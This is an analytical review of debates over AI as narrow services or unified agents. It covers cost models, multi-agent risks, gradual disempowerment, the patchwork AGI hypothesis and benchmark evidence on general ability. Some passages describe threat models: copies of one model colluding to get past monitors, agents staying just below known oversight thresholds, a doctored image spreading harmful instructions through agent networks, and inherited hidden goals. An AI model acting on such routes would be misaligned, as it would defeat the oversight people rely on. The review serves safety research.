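Ngo accepted systems made of parts but objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, each part's job. He thought a system free to organise itself would perform better. Drexler needs the requirement because his safety case assumes that each service does a known task. Without it, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and calling a system's parts services would not make it safer.

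Suppose that 2% of the relevant information is lost each time one service hands work to another. After ten hand-offs, about 82% remains (0.98¹⁰), and that loss could easily turn a good plan into a bad one. But a person or another program can inspect the work at each hand-off. Hand-offs therefore make services less competitive but easier to supervise than a single network, which has no such inspection points unless its developers add them.

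Ngo's next argument would hold even if every task divided perfectly. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and an accountant both have to read documents, remember them, notice contradictions and work out what a client wants. If many services need the same faculties, building them once would probably be more efficient. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because developers would not have to keep retraining it. Ngo wrote that such a system looks much more like the AGI that safety researchers worry about.

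Something also has to combine the services. Ngo called this an overseer and thought it would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long-term plans. A goal-directed overseer could use all the other services for its own purposes, even if each of them was bounded. Shah replied that the overseer could also consist of bounded services, with the kind of monitoring Drexler proposed and limits on the information each one received. They agreed that their dispute was about how well tasks decompose.

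Shah was more sceptical of Drexler on performance, and wrote in his summary of Drexler's report that end-to-end training usually beats a structured approach wherever it is possible. In end-to-end training, one network turns raw data into the final result, and training adjusts the whole network according to how good that result is. In a structured approach, engineers design separate stages, such as one that finds edges in an image and another that recognises shapes. End-to-end training had already outperformed structured approaches in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah expected services to arrive first because structured approaches need less computing, but he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

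End-to-end training needs a way to score the final result, which limits how far Shah's point extends. A translation program can learn from millions of scored sentences, but a government's energy policy produces one result after several decades, so nobody can train a system on thousands of finished examples. Shah himself said that existing training techniques all produce systems that optimise over a limited span of time. The advantage of end-to-end training is therefore best established for short, frequent tasks, which also suit Drexler's services, and it is harder to say what would win at work that takes years.

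Ngo also argued from the example of humans, the only general intelligence we know, who are individual agents with open-ended goals. Shah preferred to predict from how earlier technologies had developed. If only one comparison could be used, Shah's seems better to me than one with evolution, though, as Ngo pointed out, no earlier technology could do everything people do.

### The pull towards agency

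Competition could also favour agents over tools, as Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a human check takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also describes chess contests in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 they were losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

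Shah thought people would remain in charge of important strategic decisions for a long time, because they are cautious and checking a plan takes much less work than making one. But the pressure to remove them grows as software improves. In a made-up example, software spends 90 hours on a plan and a manager spends 10 hours checking it, so removing the manager would save only 10% of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, it needs 0.9 hours and the manager still needs 10, so removing the manager would make the process about 12 times faster.

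Whether anyone gives in to that pressure depends on how long the decision can wait. A company that revises its strategy once a year can spare ten hours, but a trading firm may not be able to spare a second. In a review of Drexler's report, which Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Peter McCluskey guessed that human checks might delay a cure for cancer by anywhere from hours to months. He had not found a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but he thought this one came uncomfortably close.

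Gwern also argues that agents learn better. A system that chooses its own examples can concentrate on the difficult ones. In a simple problem, this reduces the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that could mean about ten examples instead of a thousand. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because the agent can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it doesn't account for the mistakes the agent makes while learning.

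The essay uses "action" broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine and a program's choice of settings for a training run. A system could make all these choices and still leave every decision in the outside world to a person, which is what Karnofsky meant by a tool. Robotics is better evidence for Gwern's argument. Random arm movements almost never pick anything up, so a robot has to try its best movement so far, see what happens and improve on it.

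The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered that language models get most of their ability from prediction. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing used to build GPT-3.5 went into training it to predict text, and that a little further training turned it into a useful chatbot. He accepted that people would build agents, but expected large predictors to do most of the intellectual work. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that a system must act to become intelligent, though it describes one model from 2022 and the proportion could change.

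Barak's reply gives little reason to expect that we can avoid agents. If prediction takes nearly all the effort, turning a finished predictor into an agent takes little more work, and people have an economic reason to do it, as Gwern argues. But that reason applies as much to a narrow trading program as to a broad model. Explaining why the agents would also be broad requires looking at the cost of building them.

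### The cost of one model and of many

Four years after Drexler's report, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that it had missed the importance of foundation models. He thought it suggested that developers would train a new system from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. That might make sense when training is cheap, but it is wasteful when each system needs an enormous amount of computing.

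Suppose there are n tasks. If a separate system costs S, automating all of them costs nS. If a developer can build one adaptable model for F and fit it to each task for A, the total is F + nA. The adaptable model is cheaper when

n > F / (S − A),

as long as A is smaller than S. Barnett's illustrative figures were S = $1 trillion, F = $999 billion and A = $1 billion. One task then costs $1 trillion either way, while ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems and $1.009 trillion with the adaptable model.

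These figures make the broad model look unbeatable because one narrow system is assumed to cost as much as the broad model and its first adaptation combined. The table adds a hypothetical case in which a narrow system costs only $20 billion.

| Tasks | Separate systems at $1 trillion each | Separate systems at $20 billion each | One adaptable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
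| 10 | $10 trillion | $200 billion | $1.009 trillion |
| 53 | $53 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $1.052 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $2 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

In the invented case, the adaptable model becomes cheaper only at the 53rd task. Its advantage depends on how much the tasks have in common. This is another form of Ngo's argument about shared faculties. Writing contracts and summarising court cases need much of the same knowledge, so two separate systems would each have to learn nearly all of it. Folding proteins and driving a lorry have far less in common, so a developer might do better to build a separate system for each.

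Barnett also concluded that an adaptable model would make automation arrive in one large step, even if no single agent ever took over the world. With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others over decades. With an adaptable model, they would spend $999 billion before automating anything and could then add each task for $1 billion.

He qualified this himself, because generality comes in degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still. He guessed that training compute would have to grow by five to ten orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000 to 10 billion) between a model that could automate a few valuable tasks and one that could automate almost everything. Developers would presumably build a series of models in between and sell each one, so the step might look more like a steep staircase. How steep it is depends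 on how quickly they can increase compute, which the formula does not include.

The formula also leaves out the cost of running the systems. A broad model usually costs more per use than a smaller one built for the same job, so an owner may want to specialise it after training. If the specialised version costs D to make and saves s per use, it saves money overall once it has been used more than D/s times.

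A hypothetical translation company pays 1 cent a page to use a broad model. A smaller version would cost $400,000 to make and 0.2 cents a page to use, so it would save 0.8 cents a page and pay for itself after 50 million pages. A company that translates 100 million pages a year would come out $400,000 ahead in the first year. One that translates 2 million pages a month would need just over two years to break even, and it might reasonably decide to wait. If the price of the broad model fell to 0.5 cents a page in the meantime, the saving would shrink to 0.3 cents and the break-even point would rise to about 133 million pages.

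Common tasks are therefore likely to get specialised systems, while rare ones stay with the broad model. Some jobs may need breadth however often people do them. Barnett thought a chief executive benefits from very general ability, so cutting it to save running costs would make little sense, whereas translation could be done with far less. This revives part of Drexler's argument about efficiency, because developers who train one broad model and then run it millions of times for one purpose have a reason to remove whatever that purpose does not need. A small translation system made this way might really be unable to plan a route, although its developers would have to test that.

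### Why firms do not grow to cover everything

Hanson thought the critics who expected unified systems to win were repeating an old mistake about companies. Marx and Engels predicted that a monopolist would take over each industry and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Most scholars now reject the idea that unregulated firms would grow so large. Economists study the limits on firm size as a choice between making something and buying it. A firm tends to make something itself when the work must be closely coordinated with its central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

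AI developers face a similar choice. A large service makes sense when its tasks depend closely on one another, as Ngo's reading and writing did. When one system can specify a task clearly and check the result, it can get the work from another. Hanson was also unimpressed by the argument that modern AI systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced. He wrote that even the best of them still had a lot of structure, and he expected systems with a much wider scope to need more.

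The comparison fails on an important point, because a firm that enters a new business has to hire, train and manage people, and management becomes harder as the firm grows. A developer that adapts a model to a new task instead reuses work it has already paid for, and can run the result on as many computers as it can afford. In Barnett's example, the average cost per task falls from $1 trillion for one task to about $11 billion for a hundred. Economists consider high fixed costs followed by cheap additions a standard reason for a market to have few suppliers. Hanson's literature on firms therefore supports Barnett on this point.

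But Hanson and Barnett were largely discussing different questions. Hanson asked how many tasks one service would perform, and Barnett asked how many models the services would come from. A few companies could train broad models while thousands of others sold specialised services made from them, which is roughly what Barnett expected. He also expected a developer whose models were two orders of magnitude behind in computing to have almost no customers. That is hard to reconcile with his own point about running costs, because a company that needs adequate translation at the lowest price may be satisfied with an older or smaller model.

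Hanson argued that if large AI providers are dangerous, governments should remove other incentives for technology firms to grow. His examples include pools of shared patents, taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulation. Fixed compliance costs make safety policy difficult because a rule that costs every developer, say, $50 million would hardly affect a company spending billions but could drive a small one out of the market.

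### Faults in a shared base model

Services built from one base model may share its faults. Suppose twenty services do similar work, and any newly trained model has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. On average, one service will be faulty whether developers train twenty models or adapt a single one. But with twenty independent models, there is a 64% chance that at least one service is faulty and practically no chance that all of them are. With one shared model, there is a 95% chance that no service is faulty and a 5% chance that all twenty are.

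The shared model would be preferable for many products, because most of the time nothing goes wrong. It is much worse than separate models when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If one bank's fraud detector fails, customers can move to another bank, but if every detector fails on the same day, they have nowhere to go. Real systems fall between fully shared and fully independent failures. Further training can remove a fault from one service or introduce a new one in another, and developers who use different base models may still have trained them on much of the same text.

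Bostrom's point about copies would apply if the base model had a wrong goal, because services made from that model might all keep the goal even after being adapted to different tasks. Shutting one down would then do little to stop the others, and they would be poor at finding faults in one another's plans. Experiments are needed to find out whether a goal could survive that adaptation. If it could, selling broad capability as separate services would provide much less protection than Drexler hoped.

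On the other hand, a high F means few companies can afford to train the leading models, so regulators have few developers to watch. An inspector with staff for twenty examinations could examine one shared model twenty times instead of examining twenty separate models once each. A developer that finds a fault can also repair the base model once, although every company that adapted the old version still has to replace it. Barnett thought this advantage roughly offset the danger of inherited faults.

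Concentrating inspection on a few developers works well for faults that a careful examiner can find, but a fault that nobody knows how to detect will pass into every service however few developers there are. Watching those developers also stops being enough once somebody publishes or steals a trained model, because anyone who obtains it avoids F and pays only A for each new use.

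## Theory: dangers that arise between systems

Inspectors can at least look for faults in a shared base model, but groups of systems can also do harm when every member works as its developer intended and no single system contains the fault. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways this can happen. It leaves out dangers that would arise in much the same way with one system, such as ordinary misalignment.

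"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, usually to the detriment of someone else.

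### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Driving on the left or the right is safe only if everyone chooses the same side. To show that AI systems can miscoordinate in a similar way, Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as systems get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in a split second or sending messages uses too many resources.

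Communication helps less when agents want different things. In one of the report's examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If the town has 30 restaurants with 40 tables each, 40 users with such assistants would take all 1,200 tables and eat at only 40 of them. Each assistant has done what its user wanted, and a user who stopped doing this alone would gain nothing. The restaurants could solve this problem by charging deposits, but no developer could find it by testing one assistant. The same problem arises when agents manage a shared fishery or advise rival armies. More capable agents may then make the result worse, because each pursues its own side's interests more effectively.

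Collusion can arise without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations equally split sales of 1,000 litres a day and each earns 10 cents a litre, or $50 a day. If one undercuts the other by a cent, it sells all 1,000 litres and earns $90 that day. If the rival responds the next day and both stations' earnings fall to 2 cents a litre, each makes $10 a day. After two days, the station that cut its price has made $100, the same as if it had left its price alone, and from the third day it is worse off. A pricing program can learn this by trial and error, although nobody has told it to fix prices. A rival that responds within minutes leaves almost no time to profit from a cut, so fast programs make this kind of collusion easier.

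Collusion also threatens safety methods in which one AI system checks another. Drexler thought designers could prevent it by varying the systems and limiting communication between them. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few researchers have tested whether such methods withstand collusion.

### Errors that spread

Small errors can also add up as work passes between systems. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A developer testing a single rewrite might well accept the loss at each step, which was roughly 6%. GPT-3.5 is an old model and some of the styles were humorous, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems, but any steady loss compounds in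 the same way.

Two rules that are reasonable alone can also produce an absurd result together. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, while the rival always charges 25% more than the first seller because it has better reviews. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $1 million after 47 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller's price were fixed.

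Attackers can deliberately exploit the connections between systems. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For instance, if the number of compromised agents doubles every round, an attack that starts with one agent reaches a million in 20 rounds.

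Hammond and colleagues also warn that narrow tools can be dangerous in combination. One system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them, and together they could design a toxic compound that none could design alone. A group of systems might even acquire a goal that none of its members has, such as keeping itself running. Hammond and colleagues admit that this is speculative, and they knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

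### Competition that removes people

So far, somebody could usually notice the damage and stop the systems. Several writers have asked what happens if competition gradually removes the people who would do so.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with one malicious system surprising its makers. His alternative has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which causes a slow catastrophe. For example, a city that rewards its police for a fall in reported crime may get one because victims have stopped reporting. A more capable system would find more ways to improve the figure, and officials who rely on it would see only progress. None of this requires an agent with a hidden aim. In the second part, training favours patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as competition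 does in economies and ecosystems, until those patterns dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. This part is closer to Bostrom's fear of agents that seek power.

Two years later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. His plainest examples are wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, explained that a market's structure and roles account for such a process better than the choices of particular firms do. In one story, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. Closing one company in the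 web would change little, because a competitor would take over its work.

A critic of the story pointed out that a company aligned with its shareholders could also be automated, efficient and part of the web. At what point would such a company use its resources against its shareholders' interests? A convincing answer has to explain how people lose their influence over companies they still own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies and governments both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because employers need workers and states need taxpayers. Pay for work has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on that pay, account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems did the work, people would lose much of both kinds of influence. For example, a state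 funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens a voice.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this. Suppose firms that keep people in charge of decisions produce 90% of an industry's output and grow by 5% a year, while firms that leave decisions to AI produce the rest and grow by 15%. The two groups are about equal after 24 years, and after 50 years the first produces less than a tenth of the output, even though no manager has changed policy. Expecting automation also speeds up the process, since people have less reason to train for work that a machine will soon do, and employers have less reason to train them.

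In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This would be a catastrophe even if every business served its owners at first.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. The society they describe moves towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people in the past have organised against technologies that threatened them. In the example above, a law that required every firm to keep people in charge would remove the difference in growth rates, and the shares would stay at 90% and 10%.

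The criticism is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the proceeds on influencing governments and public opinion. Timing therefore matters, because a strike works while employers need workers but may be useless twenty years later. Jedlička does not promise that resistance would end well. He thinks the most serious disruptions may come from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

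### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider another possibility, that a patchwork AGI, a network of limited agents, arrives before any single system that is general by itself. They point out that most alignment methods assume one powerful system, which its developer can test and correct before releasing it. If general capability first appeared in a network of agents with many owners, nobody could do this for the whole network.

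In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue, net income and other figures from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines everything into a summary.

This shows how delegation works, but it is weak evidence that networks will reach general intelligence first. The agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. Tomašev and colleagues also rely on individual models having uneven abilities, and mention that most could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. That limit has risen quickly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testing organisation METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could complete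 tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time.

Tomašev and colleagues' argument from price is stronger because it applies even if single models are very good. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best model becomes much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. They therefore expect progress to come largely from better ways of directing many agents. Suppose the best model costs $1 a task and specialists cost 5 cents. A router, a program that chooses a model for each task, could send 950 of every 1,000 tasks to specialists and reduce the bill from $1,000 to $97.50. But the other 50 tasks are presumably the hardest, and if they all go to one model, the network's general ability depends mostly on that model.

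How quickly a patchwork forms depends on how easily agents can find and use one another's skills. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make this easier. If connecting agents comes to take almost no effort, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A better orchestrator could also make the whole network suddenly more capable without any change to the individual agents. Some members might be people, hired for narrow jobs by a network that sets the objectives itself.

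No developer would announce the arrival of a patchwork AGI, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signs to watch for:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general intelligence.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become rapidly harder.
- New combinations of agents produce new abilities more and more often.
- Some agents settle into a stable, closely connected cluster, which the authors call an "intelligence core".

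All of these signs could develop gradually, in which case the trend would be more informative than any threshold. The first sign is also hard to establish, because an agent that fails at a task alone may only have needed a better prompt or another tool. Monitors would have to rule this out for every agent in the group.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with four layers of protection. They acknowledge the weaknesses of each layer.

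| Layer | Typical measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limited access to the outside world, verified owners, automatic halts, deposits that an agent loses if it misbehaves | Every useful connection to the outside is also a way for harm to get out |
| Baseline safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop the agent | Strict containment may be impossible, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are still limited |
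| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for investigating accidents | Agents may stay just below a known threshold, and people cannot follow the volume of activity |
| Regulation | Liability, common standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Somebody could take control of the central institutions |

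Under some of the market rules, agents would pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge a high fee for such text and a low one for new, verifiable information. Other rules would keep dangerous abilities apart. An agent that runs code could call one that retrieves data only through a monitored gateway.

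Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers are much stronger if they fail for different reasons. But they also suggest that agents may be copies of one model, and count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against one another. Hammond and colleagues list this similarity as a risk. If the AI systems that monitor the market also run on that model, one successful trick could get past several layers.

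### Whether the systems have to be narrow

Most of these mechanisms require many systems, but those systems can be broad. Each restaurant assistant could be capable of almost any office job, and the systems in the first part of Christiano's story are not meant to be narrow tools. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly all cognitive work, and millions of copies of a single broad model would meet that requirement at least as well as a million specialists. Only the patchwork hypothesis depends on specialisation, and even its specialists may be copies of one broad model with different tools and instructions.

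Similarity between systems matters more than breadth in several cases. Copies of one model are likely to follow the same convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, so they should miscoordinate less. They may also conflict less. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing its own copy can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so both will do better if it cooperates. But this readiness to cooperate also makes copies poor at checking one another.

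A researcher who expects one broad model to dominate still has reason to study how its copies interact with one another and with rival models. The case for studying groups of agents therefore does not depend on AI consisting of narrow systems.

### Whether aligned members are enough

Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent is not enough, where an aligned agent is one that acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. They are clearly right on that definition, because the restaurant assistants were aligned and still emptied the restaurants. Other writers call a system aligned if it does good more generally. An agent aligned in this stronger sense would reserve only one table, but it might still pull over to the wrong side for an ambulance or pass on a slightly inaccurate summary. Better values would not prevent those failures, because they come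 from what the agent doesn't know.

Aligned agents could help people escape some of these traps. An assistant might warn its user that everyone is making the same reservations, or negotiate a limit with the other assistants and check that they keep to it. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could mediate disputes and monitor agreements. This works best when everyone would gain from an agreement, and much less well when one side expects to win.

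Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent the slow loss of human influence, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. Much of the remedy for that lies outside the AI systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

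Alignment is still necessary. Tomašev and colleagues require it of every agent that enters their market, and a network of misaligned agents would have all the problems described in this section and the previous one.

### A market as safeguard and as danger

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because the reasoning inside one large model is hard to inspect. Overseers can see transactions between agents and slow them down, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. This is an advantage, but the reasoning inside each agent remains just as hard to inspect. Overseers who rely on message records would also miss collusion like that of the petrol stations, which communicated only through their prices.

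A market also brings the competitive pressure feared by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and if customers cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one, they will tend to buy the careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. They concede that it is often impossible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance, which makes it hard to decide what a certificate should require.

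In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) accepts the patchwork hypothesis and proposes removing this disadvantage by making the checks compulsory. One part of the system would set the terms of a task, another would carry it out, and a third would verify the result before releasing it. This is sensible for the same reason companies don't let employees approve their own expenses. However, Ruan's organisation, the NetX Foundation, promotes a blockchain and token built for this purpose. The working paper has not passed peer review, and its main case study is a design nobody has tried in practice.

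Compulsory checks need somebody to enforce them, and whoever controls the register of agents and can halt trading could also switch off the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a company, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture these institutions. The institutions could also have too little power. If owners can move their agents to a cheaper market with fewer checks, competition between markets will recreate the pressure the rules were meant to remove.

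## Experiments: broad models against specialised ones

Researchers can measure two things that the theoretical arguments left open. One is how much different tasks have in common, which largely determines whether one adaptable model costs less than many separate ones. The other is how often a group of agents does better than a single agent, which Ngo and Shah could only argue about in 2019.

### Whether ability is general

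In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

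Factor analysis, and a close relative called principal component analysis, look for one underlying quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, or spread, in the scores. If there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%. If every pair of those tests has a correlation of 0.71, it rises to 77%.

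Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and one general factor explained about 66% of the variance. In people the figure is usually 40 to 50%. The gap may be partly due to the tests, which were long, very consistent and entirely verbal or mathematical. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the general factor's share at 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. An earlier study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These were far from independent, since comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51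 with reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Some of this agreement arises because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on any two tests look correlated if the sample covers enough years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, gives this warning about its own figures, in which benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, have a median correlation of 0.68.

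Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect. For each test, he fitted a straight line to scores against release dates and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Across 19 models and five tests, the share explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%. A model that is good for its age at one test is therefore usually good for its age at the others. Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened to 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. That figure comes from four models, which he says are too few to confirm a change.

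After Krakauer subtracted the general factor, scores on difficult mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. Seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation underneath the general ability. I think the subtraction itself produces most of this negative tilt. His general factor is almost a plain average of the five tests, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone forces the average correlation to about −1/4, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The groupings are better evidence of specialisation than the negative correlations.

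*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the widest collection of scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, and most scores came from the companies that made the models. In subsets without gaps, which had between 6 and 42 models, one component explained 78 to 90% of the variance. The second component separated coding and work with long documents from web search and competition mathematics, rather than ranking models by strength. Scores on five well-chosen benchmarks typically predicted a model's other scores to within about four points.

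Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways a strong general factor can arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one separately. Both worlds would produce similar scores. Epoch AI found one general component that accounted for about half the variance, and a much weaker second one on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Those models were relatively good at operating computers and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent explanation is right, each new task needs its own expensive training data, and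 the adaptation cost in Barnett's comparison is higher than his example assumed.

The estimates also depend on which models and tests researchers include. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) finds that one factor dominates when weak and strong models are mixed, but the stronger half of models on several leaderboards differ in roughly three to five independent ways. A more varied set of 31 tests raised the estimate to about seven for all the models and six for the stronger half. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most academic subjects align closely with the general factor, and mathematics and physics align with it least.

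None of these methods can detect a weakness that every model shares, because they only compare models with one another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) instead compares abilities within each system. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was much the same in every system, so a system with a high general score can still have a serious gap.

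The samples also consist of language models, which are all fairly broad. Adding a few hundred programs like AlphaGo, each excellent at one test and very bad at the rest, would weaken the general factor considerably. The studies are good evidence that broad models differ mainly in overall strength, but to find out whether a broad model beats a narrow one, researchers have to test both on the same task.

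### Head-to-head tests

History contains examples of both outcomes. Narrow training made AlphaGo superhuman at Go. But according to Epoch AI, when large language models began to improve quickly, models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

A recent comparison in biology also favours breadth. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general model for science with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, against 2.57 for the specialist, and 72.70 on a protein function task, against 19.79. The developers think stronger general reasoning let their model learn more from the same data. However, their model was also larger, they had rewritten the data in more fluent language, and they ran the test themselves. The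 comparison cannot separate the effect of breadth from the effect of size, though breadth and size often go together in practice, as Barnett's cost comparison would suggest. The result is also little guide to how a general model would compare with programs that predict protein structures, which are built quite differently.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can interpret images from real experiments in their scientific context. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best of the four reached 29.0%, ahead of several middling general models. This suggests that scientific training did not make up for weaker general reasoning, but four models is a very small sample, and the models in the two groups may also differ in size and age. A fairer test would compare two copies of the same base model, only one of which had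 been given scientific training.

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares general and specialist models, which take both pictures and text, on medical imaging. Specialists often did better on the kinds of image they had trained on, but general models given some further training for the task frequently matched or beat them. These general models were also a reasonable alternative on rare kinds of image that the specialists had not seen.

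The second result is slightly unfair to the specialised models, because the study used them as supplied, without training them for the task. But hospitals do face this choice. A hospital with thousands of labelled scans and staff who can train a model may do best to adapt a general one, while a hospital without these resources has more reason to use a ready-made specialised model. The adapted model would start out general but be used for a narrow task, as Drexler expected in 2023.

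Published scores in computer security are no basis for comparing general and specialised AI systems. Developers have built both kinds to help penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found that specialised systems report success rates of 60 to 96%, but on tests designed for their own kinds of attack. General systems usually take broader, shared tests. A program that succeeds in 90% of attacks on one type of website could easily be worse overall than one that succeeds in half of a difficult mixture. The survey still recommends specialised systems for well-defined targets, where training for the domain consistently improves results. These systems are brittle on cases outside their training.

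### Small models, price and reliability

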